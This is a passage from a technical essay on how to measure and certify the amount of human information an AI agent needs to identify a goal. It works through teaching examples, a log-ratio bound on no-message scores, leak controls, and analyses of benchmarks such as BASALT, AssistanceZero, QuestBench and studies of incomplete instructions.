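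Milli and Dragan prove that it is safer for a learner to assume that a person is behaving ordinarily than to assume that the person is teaching. When the person is behaving ordinarily, a learner that assumes so does as well as possible, so a learner that expects teaching can't do better. The proof assumes that the first learner does no worse when the person tries to teach. Wrongly assuming ordinary behaviour therefore gives results at least as good as wrongly assuming teaching.

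Milli and Dragan also tested both learners on the routes that Ho and colleagues had collected on the coloured tiles. As predicted, expecting teaching from people who weren't teaching was the worse mistake. Surprisingly, the learner that expected teaching did slightly worse even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Milli and Dragan found some evidence that this was because people vary in how much they teach, but letting the learner estimate how much each person was teaching didn't help.

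### How often people get labels wrong

The experiments with faces and maps had no wrong labels, because the software filled in the correct label or drew the best route. Real labels contain mistakes, and even a 10% error rate almost halves the information the agent can get from a yes/no answer.

A designer can estimate the error rate by having two people label the same cases. If each person gets a share *p* of yes/no labels wrong, independently of the other, they agree on (1 − *p*)² + *p*² of the cases. Agreement of 82% therefore implies an error rate of 10%. Agreement of 75% implies an error rate of about 15%, and each label then carries at most 0.4 bits.

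This estimate is too low if both people misunderstand the same cases and so agree on the wrong label. It is too high if they disagree because they want different things, which is common when the labels are preferences. Having one person label the same cases twice, some weeks apart, avoids confusing different tastes with mistakes, but it still misses any mistake the person makes both times.

### Questions the user can't answer

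The most informative question for an agent to ask may be one the user can't answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this by removing information from reports of software problems. A model asked questions about each incomplete report, and GPT-5, which had the full report, answered as the user. A coding agent then tried to fix the problem using the answers. A question counted as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the incomplete one didn't.

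| Who asks the questions | Questions per report | Answerable | Problems fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | – | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 33.9% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 36.9% | 35.6% |
| A small model trained to ask useful, answerable questions | 3.0 | 37.3% | 36.8% |
| The same model trained without the reward for answerable questions | 2.5 | 34.1% | 24.4% |
| Nobody, but the agent has the full report | 0 | – | 41.6% |

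In one case, the user reported unwanted spaces in a PDF. To answer GPT-5's questions, the user would have had to provide an intermediate file and say whether it contained actual spaces or spacing added by the typesetting program, and few users could tell which. The small model's request was for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. The questions users could answer were generally about something they could see or copy, such as an error message or a version number.

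The paper concludes that unanswerable questions do active harm by cluttering the information the agent receives, but the table supports this only weakly. Without the reward for answerable questions, the answerable share fell by just three points and the share of problems fixed by twelve. GPT-5 Nano had about the same answerable share and did better, so something else about the questions probably changed as well.

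The 37% figure also doesn't measure real people. A user may know less than the full report contains, or could find out more by running a command and copying the result.

Even so, a designer should calculate the minimum using only cases the person can judge. Suppose the person who wants to delete old files doesn't recognise the old installer and can't say whether to delete it. Only that file separates "old files" from "screenshots", so labels for the other three files can't identify the goal. The designer would have to add another case, such as an old document.

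### Reporting three figures

To show how far people are from the minimum, a designer can report it next to the number of examples that guided and unguided teachers need. This takes four steps:

1. Calculate the minimum for the intended goal, using only cases that people can judge.
2. Assign people at random to two groups, and explain the goal and its alternatives to both. Give one group instructions for choosing examples, and pay both groups more for identifying the goal with fewer examples.
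3. After each example, have a program remove the goals it rules out. Record how many examples each person needs before only the intended goal and its equivalents remain.
4. For each group, report the number of examples by which half the people had identified the goal, and the share who never did.

The program in step three acts as an ideal learner, so a weak agent can't make the teachers look worse than they are. Step four uses half the group because an average over the successful teachers would hide the failures. In the experiment with faces, 63 of the 80 unguided teachers never identified the goal, so that group never reached the halfway mark and has no number for this step.

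No study here reports all three figures in this form, but their results give an idea of the gaps.

| Study | Calculated minimum | Guided teachers | Unguided teachers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khan and colleagues | 2 cards | not tested | about 8 cards on average |
| Cakmak and Thomaz | 4, 6 or 10 faces | 51% identified the goal, 21% with the minimum | 21% identified the goal, 1% with the minimum |
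| Cakmak and Lopes | the routes their program chose | 43% matched the program | 13% matched the program |

The guided figure is a sensible number of examples for a benchmark whose designers choose them carefully, and the unguided figure suits a benchmark meant to represent ordinary users. Judging an agent against the minimum alone can make it look worse than it is. If a benchmark gives an agent four faces chosen by an unguided person, several goals will usually still fit, and even an ideal learner would have to guess between them. The program from step three can list those goals, which lets the designer calculate the best score an agent could expect from those four faces.

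## Showing that a benchmark cannot be passed without human information

The minimums so far assume that the agent has to identify the goal, but an agent can score well on some benchmarks without doing so. To find out how much human information a benchmark requires, its designer can compare the score of an agent that receives a message about the goal with the *no-message score*, which an agent gets when it receives no human information about the goal.

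### Guessing the message

Suppose an agent drafts invoices for a company whose house style consists of ten yes/no choices, such as whether the day goes before the month and whether tax has its own line. That makes 1,024 possible styles. The benchmark picks one at random, and the agent passes if it gets all ten choices right. Someone at the company sends the agent a message of *b* bits about the style, and the agent then passes with probability *s*.

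Without the message, the agent can make one up. It picks one of the 2ᵇ possible messages at random and acts as if the company had sent it. The chance of picking the right one is 1/2ᵇ, and in that case the agent does as well as before. With a wrong message it may still pass by luck, and it can't score less than zero. Its average score is therefore at least *s*/2ᵇ. The best possible no-message score, *s*₀, can't be lower than that:

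*s*₀ ≥ *s*/2ᵇ, and therefore *b* ≥ log₂(*s*/*s*₀).

For example, if the best score without a message is 1% and an agent with a message scores 80%, the message was at least log₂ 80 ≈ 6.3 bits long, so the benchmark *certifies* 6.3 bits.

The designer doesn't need to know *b* to use this bound. Anything the human does that could differ from goal to goal counts as part of the message, including the choice of examples and the answers to the agent's questions. The argument also covers conversations, because an agent can make up the human's answers.

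The same argument appears in several fields. Chowdhury (2026), in *The Advice Complexity of Online AdWords with Hard Budgets*, applies it to programs that must make decisions before receiving all their input, and calls it a "classical principle". *Fuzzy Extractors*, a paper on making secret keys from fingerprints and similar data, proves a version for guessing a secret exactly.

Security researchers use a more general version of this bound to limit how much a leak can help an attacker. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) allows for attackers who benefit from a partly correct guess. Its result, the Miracle Theorem, holds for every prior and every way of scoring between 0 and 1, according to *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014). A designer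 can therefore use the bound when some goals are more likely than others or when agents get partial credit.

The theorem also covers messages with errors. A yes/no answer that is wrong 10% of the time can raise a score by a factor of at most 1.8, instead of 2. Ten such answers can raise it by a factor of at most 357, instead of 1,024.

### Three versions of the invoice benchmark

The number of bits a benchmark certifies depends heavily on how well an agent can do without a message. In each version below, an agent with a message passes half the time.

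| Version | Best no-message score | Bits certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The scorer checks all ten choices | 1/1,024 | 9 |
| The scorer checks only four of them | 64/1,024 | 3 |
| The style is always the same, and the company has published it | 1 | 0 |

In the first version, each invoice fits exactly one style, so an agent without a message passes one time in 1,024. The message must have contained at least log₂(0.5 × 1,024) = 9 bits. In the second version, each invoice fits 64 of the 1,024 styles, because six of the choices don't affect the score. In the third version, a developer can build the goal into the agent, as at the depot that always wants red parcels, and the agent then passes every time without a message.

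No score can be higher than 1, so a benchmark can certify at most log₂(1/*s*₀) bits, which is 10 bits for the first version and 4 for the second. This limit matters most when the goals are realistic, because people often want the same thing. If half of all companies used the same style, an agent that always assumed that style would pass half the time, and the benchmark could certify at most 1 bit, however many other styles there were.

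The certified figure is a minimum for the length of the message, and the average information in the message can be lower. Nine bits are enough to pass the first version half the time, since a nine-bit message can name any of 512 styles. When the company has one of the other 512, it can send a fixed fallback message. The agent will receive that fallback about half the time, so the fallback carries little information, and the average across all messages is only about 5.5 bits.

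### Partial credit and pass marks

Suppose the benchmark gives the agent a point for each correct choice instead of requiring all ten. An agent that guesses gets five of the ten points on average, so *s*₀ is one half and the benchmark can certify at most 1 bit. If the agent needs eight points to pass, any given invoice passes under 56 of the 1,024 styles, so the benchmark can certify up to 4.2 bits.

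The difference can be much larger. Chowdhury studies a program that sells advertising slots to companies with equal budgets. Any company will buy the first slots, which are enough to use up half of the total budget. Only a hidden half of the companies will buy the later slots. A program that knows which companies are in the hidden half saves their budgets for the later slots and earns the maximum. A program that doesn't know can spread the first slots evenly among the companies and earn exactly three quarters of the maximum.

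With 10,000 companies, a program that earns 80% of the maximum improves on the no-message score by a factor of only 0.8/0.75, which certifies 0.09 bits. But a program without information has at most an e⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of earning more than 80%. So if the pass mark is 80% and a program always exceeds it, then by Chowdhury's argument the program needs at least 144 bits. Designers who want to certify a lot of information should therefore set a pass mark that agents rarely reach without information.

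The figure can also be misleading when scores can be negative or are very small. Negative scores can make the bound fail because a wrong guess at the message can lose more points than a right one gains. The designer can fix this by adding a constant to every score so that the worst possible score is zero, and recalculating both averages. When both scores are very small, the ratio between them can still be large. A message that raises the pass rate from one in a million to one in a thousand certifies 10 bits, but the agent still almost always fails. Alvim and colleagues therefore study the difference between the two scores as well as the ratio, and a benchmark report should include both scores.

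### Why measured no-message scores are too low

For the invoices, a designer can calculate *s*₀ by counting how many styles each possible invoice satisfies. For tasks such as repairing software, nobody can list everything an agent might do, so the designer has to run agents without a message and score them. The best score is a lower limit on *s*₀, because a better agent might score higher. If the best score is below *s*₀, the certified figure will be too high.

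In a study by Pu and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.2 passed none of 31 incomplete software tasks in three attempts each, but 71% when it could ask a simulated user. Dividing 71% by zero would certify infinitely many bits. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 45% of the same tasks without asking anyone, and using that as the no-message score, GPT-5.2's result certifies only 0.66 bits. The zero also seems to result from how the researchers picked the tasks. GPT-5.2 passed every task in their two easier classes, so they had apparently sorted the tasks by whether GPT-5.2 had passed them.

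To get close to the best no-message score, the designer should give the agent all possible help short of revealing the goal, including the list of possible goals, how likely each one is and how the scoring works. The designer should also tell the agent to attempt the task anyway, because an agent that stops to ask scores zero even if it could have guessed the goal.

### The procedure

A designer can put these pieces together in five steps:

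1. Write down the goals, how likely each one is and the program that scores them. Calculate *s*₀ if possible.
2. Choose test cases in which the alternative goals call for different behaviour.
3. Freeze the agent, including its prompts, tools and hand-written rules, and only then draw the goals at random.
4. Run the agent with the full message, without a message and with the control messages described below.
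5. Look for leaks, and calculate log₂(*s*/*s*₀) with the highest no-message score found by calculation or in any run.

The parcels show why step two matters. Suppose the depot draws one of the six goals at random but tests only a large red square parcel and a small blue round one. The goals "red", "square" and "large" then produce identical labels, and the other three goals produce the opposite labels. An agent can pass half the time by guessing, without a message, so the test certifies at most 1 bit. If the depot instead tests a large red square parcel, a small red round one and a small blue square one, all six goals produce different sets of labels. The best score without a message falls to 1/6, and the test can certify the full 2.58 bits.

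Step three removes the problem with the published house style. The developers may know all 1,024 styles and how often each comes up, because *s*₀ already allows for agents that know this, but they can't know which style comes next.

### Control runs

The table shows what should happen in each run if the message is the agent's only source of information about the goal.

| What the agent receives | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
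| --- | --- | --- |
| No message | The calculated *s*₀ or less | A higher score means a leak or a mistake in the calculation |
| The full message | A high score | A low score means the agent lacks the ability or can't use the message |
| Part of the message, with *c* bits | At most 2ᶜ × *s*₀ | A higher score means the estimate of *s*₀ is too low |
| The message for another goal | The agent pursues the other goal | If it still achieves the intended goal, there is a leak |
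| Unrelated text of the same length | The same score as with no message | A higher score means that extra text helps whatever its content |

Runs with partial messages can show that an estimate of *s*₀ is too low. Suppose the estimate is 1/1,024 and the company reveals only three of its ten choices. If the estimate is right, the pass rate can rise to at most 8/1,024, or 0.8%. If the agent passes 30% of the time, it could have passed 3.75% of the time with no message by guessing the three choices. The benchmark can then certify at most 4.7 bits instead of 10.

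Swapping the messages gives another estimate of the no-message score. An agent that receives the message for a randomly chosen goal is doing nearly the same as one that guesses the message, so the estimate is its average score under the intended goal. The designer should also score the run under the goal that the message describes. A high score under that goal is good evidence that the agent follows the message, and a low score under both goals suggests that something confused the agent.

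Several studies in 2026 used controls like these, but to test instructions and shared experience rather than to certify information about a goal. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) compares agents that receive both paragraphs of their instructions, either one alone, or neither. In two more conditions, agents receive the paragraph written for a different family of tasks, or meaningless symbols with exactly as many tokens as the original. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) replaces a data-science guide with a guide to setting up office supplies that has the same format and is within 1% of its length.

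The control in *MetaShare* (2026) changes even less. The agents receive records of what others tried and how it failed. For the control, the researchers shuffled the descriptions, so that a failure might appear next to an unrelated approach. The agents still saw the same number of records in the same format, so a drop in performance would show that they had been using the link between approach and result.

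### Leaks through the starting state

An agent can learn a goal from the state of its surroundings. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that infers what a person wanted from how the world looks now. It considers everything the person could have done before the agent arrived, and ranks reward functions higher if a person acting on them would probably have produced the present state.

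In one simulated test, the robot's own reward was zero whatever it did, so it had no instructions. It found three apple trees and a basket with two apples, and it knew that the basket had started out empty. It inferred that the person wanted apples in the basket and began to harvest them. In another test, the robot's only instruction was to go to a purple door. It saw that one of two batteries was missing and that a toy train was still running, and inferred that it should keep the train supplied with batteries.

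In these settings, a benchmark of how well robots learn from demonstrations would count information already in the basket as if it had come from the demonstrations.

The method failed when the person would never have affected the object. In one room, the vase was nowhere near the person's route, so the robot could infer nothing from finding it unbroken, and broke it on the way to its own destination. When the robot didn't know where the person had started, it considered routes that passed the vase, so it avoided breaking it. How much information leaks in this way therefore depends on what the agent knows about the past as well as on what it sees.

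*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) counts the starting state as a type of human feedback, along with rewards and punishments. A benchmark designer can likewise count it as part of the message. Otherwise, the designer should set up the surroundings before drawing the goal, so that they can't depend on the goal. In office tasks, the designer should also check the folders because, as Pu and colleagues point out, an agent may recover missing information just by listing a folder's contents. Last month's invoices, for example, would show it the whole house style.

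### Leaks through the scorer

An agent or its developers can also learn the goal from earlier scores. Suppose the company's style stays the same between attempts, and the scorer reports how many of the ten choices were right. The agent can change one choice at a time and see whether the score goes up or down. After ten scores, it knows the whole style. If the scorer reports only whether the agent passed, it has about a 1% chance of passing in ten attempts.

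*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a general limit on how likely researchers are to be misled when they keep testing ideas on the same hidden data. If the earlier results fit into *k* bits, they can lead the researcher to continue in at most 2ᵏ different ways, so the chance that the next test is misleading grows by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. A test with a 0.1% chance of misleading someone who has seen no results could have a chance of up to 3.2% after five bits of results.

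One of their remedies is to let the researcher access the hidden data only through a program. If a result from the training data also holds on the hidden data, the program returns one bit to confirm it. Otherwise, it gives a more detailed answer with random noise added. A simpler option for a benchmark designer is to draw new goals after each score.

The certificate can still be useful if a leak is limited in size. If developers could have learned at most *k* bits about the goal from earlier scores, the message and the leak together must supply at least log₂(*s*/*s*₀) bits, where *s*₀ is the score without either. The message must therefore supply at least log₂(*s*/*s*₀) − *k* bits.

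### Leaks through public descriptions and hand-written rules

Developers can read the description of a published task. The BASALT competition, for example, uses four fixed Minecraft tasks, such as making a waterfall and photographing it, each with a public description in English. A developer who has read the waterfall description can write a rule that helps the agent build waterfalls. The agent's score then reflects what the developer understood as well as what the agent learned from human feedback. If the agent uses a language model, the description may also have been in the model's training data.

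Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report in *BEDD* that many methods seemed to solve an earlier Minecraft task, finding a diamond, but often only because developers had helped the agent. Some developers gave the agent information about the game that it was supposed to work out from the picture. Others used action shaping, which builds in human knowledge by changing the actions the agent can take. The BASALT rules allow action shaping if researchers apply it to every method they compare. This makes the comparison fairer, but every agent still gets human knowledge about the task from a source other than the feedback.

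Drawing the goal after freezing the agent prevents both kinds of leak, as long as nobody changes the agent afterwards. The agent can keep a rule that helps with every goal in the class, such as "find out the date format first", because the rule improves its method without revealing which goal the human has.

### What teaching dimension adds

A certificate shows how much information the agent received, and the teaching dimension can help show where that information came from. If an agent identifies every goal in a class from fewer examples than the teaching dimension, it must have used something besides the examples, which could be a prior, a convention it shares with the person who chose the examples, or a leak.

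For the six goals in the downloads folder, the earlier results separate these explanations.

| Examples the agent needs to identify any of the six goals | What could explain it |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | It rules out goals that don't fit |
| 2 | It also ranks the goals by how likely they are |
| 1 | It shares a table of agreed examples with the teacher |
| 0 | A leak |

For this to work, the agent has to succeed reliably on every goal, because the goal "large files" needs only one example and a single success on another goal may be luck.

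The designer can then test the remaining explanations. If the agent is relying on a prior, it will keep choosing the same few goals in the runs without a message. To test for a convention, the designer can replace the teacher's chosen examples with random ones. An agent that relied on a convention will then need more examples, but one that relied on a leak will do as well as before.

### Can a designer inflate the figure by adding goals?

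A designer can't increase the number of bits a benchmark can certify by adding goals that the scorer treats identically, although this would increase log₂ of the number of goals. Suppose the designer of the invoice benchmark lists every style in 1,000 fonts, but the scorer doesn't check the font. The list now has 1,024,000 goals, and identifying one takes about 20 bits. But an invoice with the right ten choices passes in any font, so *s*₀ is still 1/1,024 and the benchmark can certify at most 10 bits.

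Adding goals can even lower the number of bits a benchmark can certify. Earlier, eight odd goals such as "red parcels, except small round ones" raised the number of examples needed to teach "red" from two to eight. Suppose a benchmark draws one of the six original goals and passes an agent that labels at least seven of the eight kinds of parcel correctly. The best no-message score is 1/6, so the benchmark can certify up to 2.58 bits. If the designer adds the eight odd goals and makes all 14 equally likely, an agent that always sorts by "red" passes for nine of them, namely "red" and the eight odd goals. The benchmark can then certify at most log₂(14/9), or 0.64 bits.

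Designers can use the no-message score to detect goals that make no difference to the test, but not goals that differ in a pointless way. For example, if the goal is to type a random 20-digit number that the human has just told the agent, the benchmark can certify that the agent needs 66 bits from the human, even though the agent only has to copy them. To judge whether the goals resemble anything people want, readers need the designer to publish the list of goals.

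### How many runs are enough

Pu and colleagues classify a task as one an agent can't complete without the missing information if the agent fails all three attempts. Three failures are weak evidence of this, because an agent that succeeds with probability *p* fails three times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)³. This is 5% when *p* is 63%, so at 95% confidence the success rate could be as high as 63%. A task that the agent completes one time in five has a 51% chance of being classified as one it can't complete.

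With *n* failures and no success, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n* for *n* above about 30. The last column shows the most a benchmark could certify if the designer uses this limit as the no-message score.

| Runs without a success | The success rate could still be | Most bits certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% | 0.7 |
| 10 | 26% | 1.9 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3.4 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.1 |
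| 300 | 1.0% | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 8.4 |

These limits apply to the agent the designer ran, and a better agent could exceed them. The designer can pool runs on different tasks to estimate the no-message score for the whole benchmark. Each run should use a newly drawn goal, because repeated runs on the same goal tend to succeed or fail together. If the designer used some runs to pick the hard tasks, those runs can't also count as evidence that the tasks are hard. The score with the message also needs a margin of error, and the cautious choice is the low end for *s* and the high end for *s*₀.

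Certifying 9 bits for the invoices by measurement alone would take 3,067 runs without a success. An agent that guesses would probably pass about three times in that many runs, so the designer would be unlikely to see no successes even if nothing leaked. A designer who can calculate *s*₀ should do so and use the runs to look for leaks, which takes far fewer. If a leak lets the agent pass in 5% of runs, 59 runs give a 95% chance of at least one success.

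## What existing benchmarks show when checked this way

The rules and published scores of the benchmarks below are enough for a rough estimate of what most of them can certify, although none was designed to certify how much human information an agent needs. Most lack at least one of the control runs, and in several the goal was fixed before anyone built an agent.

### BASALT: four tasks that anyone can read

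Shah and colleagues designed BASALT to test how well agents learn from people. They chose Minecraft because players pursue so many different goals in it that an agent can infer little from the world alone about which one the designer has in mind. They expected that only methods that learn from human feedback would perform well.

The four tasks are to find a cave, to make a waterfall and photograph it, to build an animal pen in a village, and to build a house in the village's style. None has a reward function. People supply a written description of each task and thousands of recorded demonstrations. They also give up to ten hours of feedback when the organisers retrain the finalists' agents. Judges then watch videos of two agents at a time and pick the better agent, and a rating system turns their choices into scores.

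An agent placed in Minecraft with no information about its task could hardly guess that it should build a pen. But the rules allow almost any method, so developers can read the public task descriptions and write the goal into the agent.

The winners did some of this in both years. A team called KAIROS won in 2021 (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*). Its agent learned from demonstrations how to walk to useful places, but programmers designed the other behaviours by hand. In the cave task, a script ended the attempt whenever an image classifier detected with high confidence that the agent was inside a cave. People had sorted the classifier's training images, about 82,000 of them, into twelve classes. Those labels could carry at most 3.6 bits each, or 294,000 bits in total, but nearly all of that information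 is about what caves, animals and water look like, and none of it is about whether anyone wants the agent to find a cave.

The runner-up, Obsidian, is counterevidence. Its agent learned only from the demonstrations, with the same method for all four tasks and very few hand-written rules. It scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.67 for KAIROS and −0.21 for the organisers' imitation agent. But demonstrations show how to build as well as what to build, so we can't tell from Obsidian's score which of the two its agent learned.

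In 2022, the entry with the most hand-written rules won clearly. The table gives some of the scores from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023).

| Agent | How people told it what to do | Cave | House | Average of four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better of two human players | read the description | 2.52 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| GoUp | scripts, labelled images and demonstrations | 0.31 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
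| UniTeam | demonstrations | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Organisers' imitation agent | demonstrations | −0.43 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | demonstrations and human comparisons | −0.35 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Random actions | nothing | −1.80 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp's agent built its house using hard-coded sequences of actions for the pillars, walls and doors, and house building was the task where it beat the other entries by the most. KAIROS had switched to a method that learns from human comparisons and finished about level with the imitation agent. This may just mean that the new method was hard to get working in four months. The organisers knew that teams can often top a leaderboard without following the competition's intent, so they gave separate prizes for interesting research, and KAIROS won one.

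BASALT can't certify any human information about the goal, because the goals are fixed and public. If the organisers instead gave a single agent one of the four tasks at random without saying which, they could certify at most 2 bits, and the agent could get even those from its starting equipment and location. An agent that starts with fences and wheat seeds should build a pen, and one that starts in the mountains with a bucket of water should make a waterfall.

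The random agent is a poor substitute for a no-message run because it doesn't attempt anything. Better controls would be an agent whose developers had only the written descriptions, or an agent trained on demonstrations of the wrong task. The ratings can't go into the formula for bits, because they can be negative and depend on which other agents took part. But the judges also answered factual questions about what each agent had achieved, and Milani and colleagues published the answers in BEDD, so someone could calculate pass rates from them.

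A small change would let BASALT certify a nonzero amount of human information. The pen may hold chickens, cows, pigs, sheep or rabbits. The organisers could freeze the agent, draw one of these five animals at random, and reveal it only through demonstrations in a village that has all five. An agent without the demonstrations would pick the right animal one time in five, so the test could certify up to 2.3 bits.

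### Gridworlds with a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, an older set of environments that DeepMind researchers released in 2017, hid part of the goal on purpose. In several of its small grids, the agent sees its reward but not the separate score researchers use to judge it. In one grid, the agent earns its reward by reaching a target, and the hidden score also penalises it for pushing a box into a corner, where it can't get the box out again.

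The visible reward fits both "reach the target" and "reach the target without doing lasting damage", and the agent receives no information about which one is intended. It can do well only if its developers gave it a general reluctance to do irreversible things, or read the hidden score and built it into the agent. Building in caution is a reasonable research aim, but it tests the agent's prior. The test can't certify any human information because the agent gets no message from a human. If the researchers randomly decided in each run whether the box mattered, and a person told the agent, the test could certify up to 1 bit.

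### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a game, built on a simplified version of Minecraft, in which the goal does change from run to run. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and the assistant has to work out how to help by watching the person. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements of blocks. If all of them were equally likely, identifying one would take more than 400 × log₂ 10 bits, or about 1,329.

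The real figure is far lower because the game draws its plans from a collection of houses that people had built earlier. Identifying one of 1,000 houses takes 10 bits. Even if everyone on Earth had contributed a house, identifying one would take only 33 bits. The assistant practises on a separate set of houses, so it needs more information than this to identify an unfamiliar plan. But the no-message score has to allow for an agent that knows the whole collection.

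The assistant can also be useful without identifying the whole house. For instance, it can dig out the foundations while knowing very little about the plan, and it can leave the decorations to the person.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their assistant with a simulated person and then with 16 real ones. Each participant built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone and with each of three assistants in an order that varied between participants. The participants didn't know which assistant they had.

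| Assistant | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built | Helpfulness according to participants (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Program trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Experienced human player | not tested | not tested | 4.0 |

With AssistanceZero, participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than they did alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often broke the other wrong ones itself. This is good evidence that it was using information from the person, because a correction is specific to the house being built.

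The comparison with building alone shows how much the assistant helps, but not how much of that help depends on information from the person. Measuring that would require an assistant that can't see the person or anything they build. The closest reported test used a version of AssistanceZero that saw the blocks but had no memory of earlier events. On balance it built nothing useful (−0.6% of the house, ±5 points), while the normal version built 25% in the same test. But the version without memory may have trained badly, and a better assistant might build more from general knowledge of houses.

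The scoring is another obstacle, because an assistant loses a point for every wrong block and can finish below zero. Laidlaw and colleagues could fix this with a pass mark, such as building a fifth of the house. They could then compare three assistants: one that watches the person, one that sees nothing, and one that watches somebody build a different house. Of the older benchmarks here, this game would need the fewest changes to certify a large number of bits.

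### Choosing the missing fact

Nobody knows the smallest amount of information the assistant needs in the building game, but in *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) that amount is known exactly. Each problem has some variables, rules that connect them and one variable to solve for. A *sufficient set* is a set of missing facts that would determine the answer, and the smallest one for each problem contains at most one fact. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, we need only the starting number to know how many are left.

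Unlike a teaching set, which has to identify one particular goal, a sufficient set has to determine the answer whatever the missing values turn out to be. This makes it more like a list of queries.

The model is given the problem and a list of possible questions, and has to choose one that would determine the answer. Some of the block-stacking problems can be solved without more information, so the right choice for those is "No questions needed". The table shows some results from tests between June 2024 and March 2025. All these models have since been replaced, so the scores don't describe current models.

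| | Logic | Block-stacking plans | School maths in words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of options | 38 | 46 | 3.5 |
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 86.8% |
| Simple search program, ten steps deep | 99.8% | 93.9% | 100% |

As the last row shows, QuestBench can't certify any human information, because a program can find the right question from the problem alone and the test ends before anyone answers it. The benchmark measures whether a model can identify what information is missing, which an agent needs to do before it can ask a person a useful question. It doesn't measure whether the model would notice that information is missing without being given a list of questions, or whether it could use the answer.

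The problem also states its goal in full. It leaves out only facts about the situation, such as whether one block is on top of another. An agent with a camera could find those out without asking.

In a useful control, Li and colleagues gave the models complete versions of the problems, then rescored each model on only the problems where it had solved at least one complete version. GPT-4o's score for choosing questions about block stacking rose from 24% to 33%, so weak planning explained part of its trouble. Scores on the logic problems hardly moved, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that reasoning well isn't enough. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the logic answers are all "true" or "false", so a model can easily get one version right by luck, and the filter removed almost nothing. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking it removed none of the 1,150 problems, so the score couldn't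 have changed.

The benchmark could certify up to 1 bit on the logic problems if it continued past the question. In these problems, the missing fact decides whether the answer is "true" or "false". A designer could make both answers equally likely, supply the fact after the question, and score the final answer. A model without the fact would then be right half the time.

### Deleting parts of the instructions

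Pu and colleagues delete one or two parts of a task's instructions at a time and run agents several times on each incomplete version. To help choose which parts to delete, they have a language model rate how much an agent would need each part and how easily the agent could guess it.

A language model also removes cases where the cut leaves a different but sensible task. For example, cutting the age range from a request for all users between 18 and 34 leaves a request for all users, and an agent that lists them all hasn't misunderstood anything. The final set has 285 versions. In 121 of them, the missing part is critical, meaning that every attempt failed. Another 94 gave mixed results, and in the other 70 the agents could fill in the missing part.

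One hundred of the versions come from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 47% of them without asking questions, 78% when it could ask a simulated user, and 100% with complete instructions. No other model passed more than 47% without asking, so we can use 47% as the no-message score. The user's answers certify log₂(78/47), or about 0.7 bits, and the complete instructions certify log₂(100/47), or about 1.1 bits.

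All three percentages are only estimates, because they depend on the researchers' choices. The 100% was guaranteed because they kept only tasks that Opus 4.5 and two other models had already passed at least once in three attempts. The 47% depends on the mix of versions, half of which they chose to be critical. If they had used only versions that agents can fill in, the no-message score would have been close to 100% and the certified figure close to zero. With only critical versions, the certified figure would probably have been much higher. A "pass" means that at least one of three attempts succeeded, so an agent had three chances to guess, and the "message" is everything the user said in all three attempts.

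The other two sources of tasks certify even less.

| Source of the tasks | Best score without questions | Best score with questions | Bits certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 47% | 78% | 0.7 |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 34% | 40% | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 79% | 91% | 0.2 |

In software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 79% of the incomplete tasks without asking questions, and it did no better when it could ask. It may have recovered the missing details from the code. All three sources are published benchmarks, so a model could also have memorized the original instructions during training. In the office tasks, the score was low for a different reason when models could ask questions. Even with complete instructions, no model fully completed more than 69% of the tasks, so many failures had nothing to do with missing information.

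The figures for MCP-Atlas vary with how much the researchers deleted and what kind of information it was. The answers certify about 0.3 bits when they deleted one part and about 0.9 bits when they deleted two. Where the missing part was background knowledge, such as which team a report is for, Opus 4.5 passed 92% of the versions with or without asking questions, so the answers certify 0 bits, though there seem to have been only 12 such versions. Where the missing part was a constraint, its pass rate rose from 37% without questions to 78% with them, which certifies about 1.1 bits.

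Asking more questions didn't mean getting more information. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its attempts and scored 74%, while Opus 4.5 asked in 73% of its attempts, with fewer questions each time, and scored 78%. Pu and colleagues also told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help or that the user was very busy. It asked 266 questions when the user was waiting and 124 when the user was busy, but its average score for partial progress was only nine points lower with the busy user. An estimate of human information based on the number of questions would have been wrong by a factor of two.

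### Newer models with incomplete instructions

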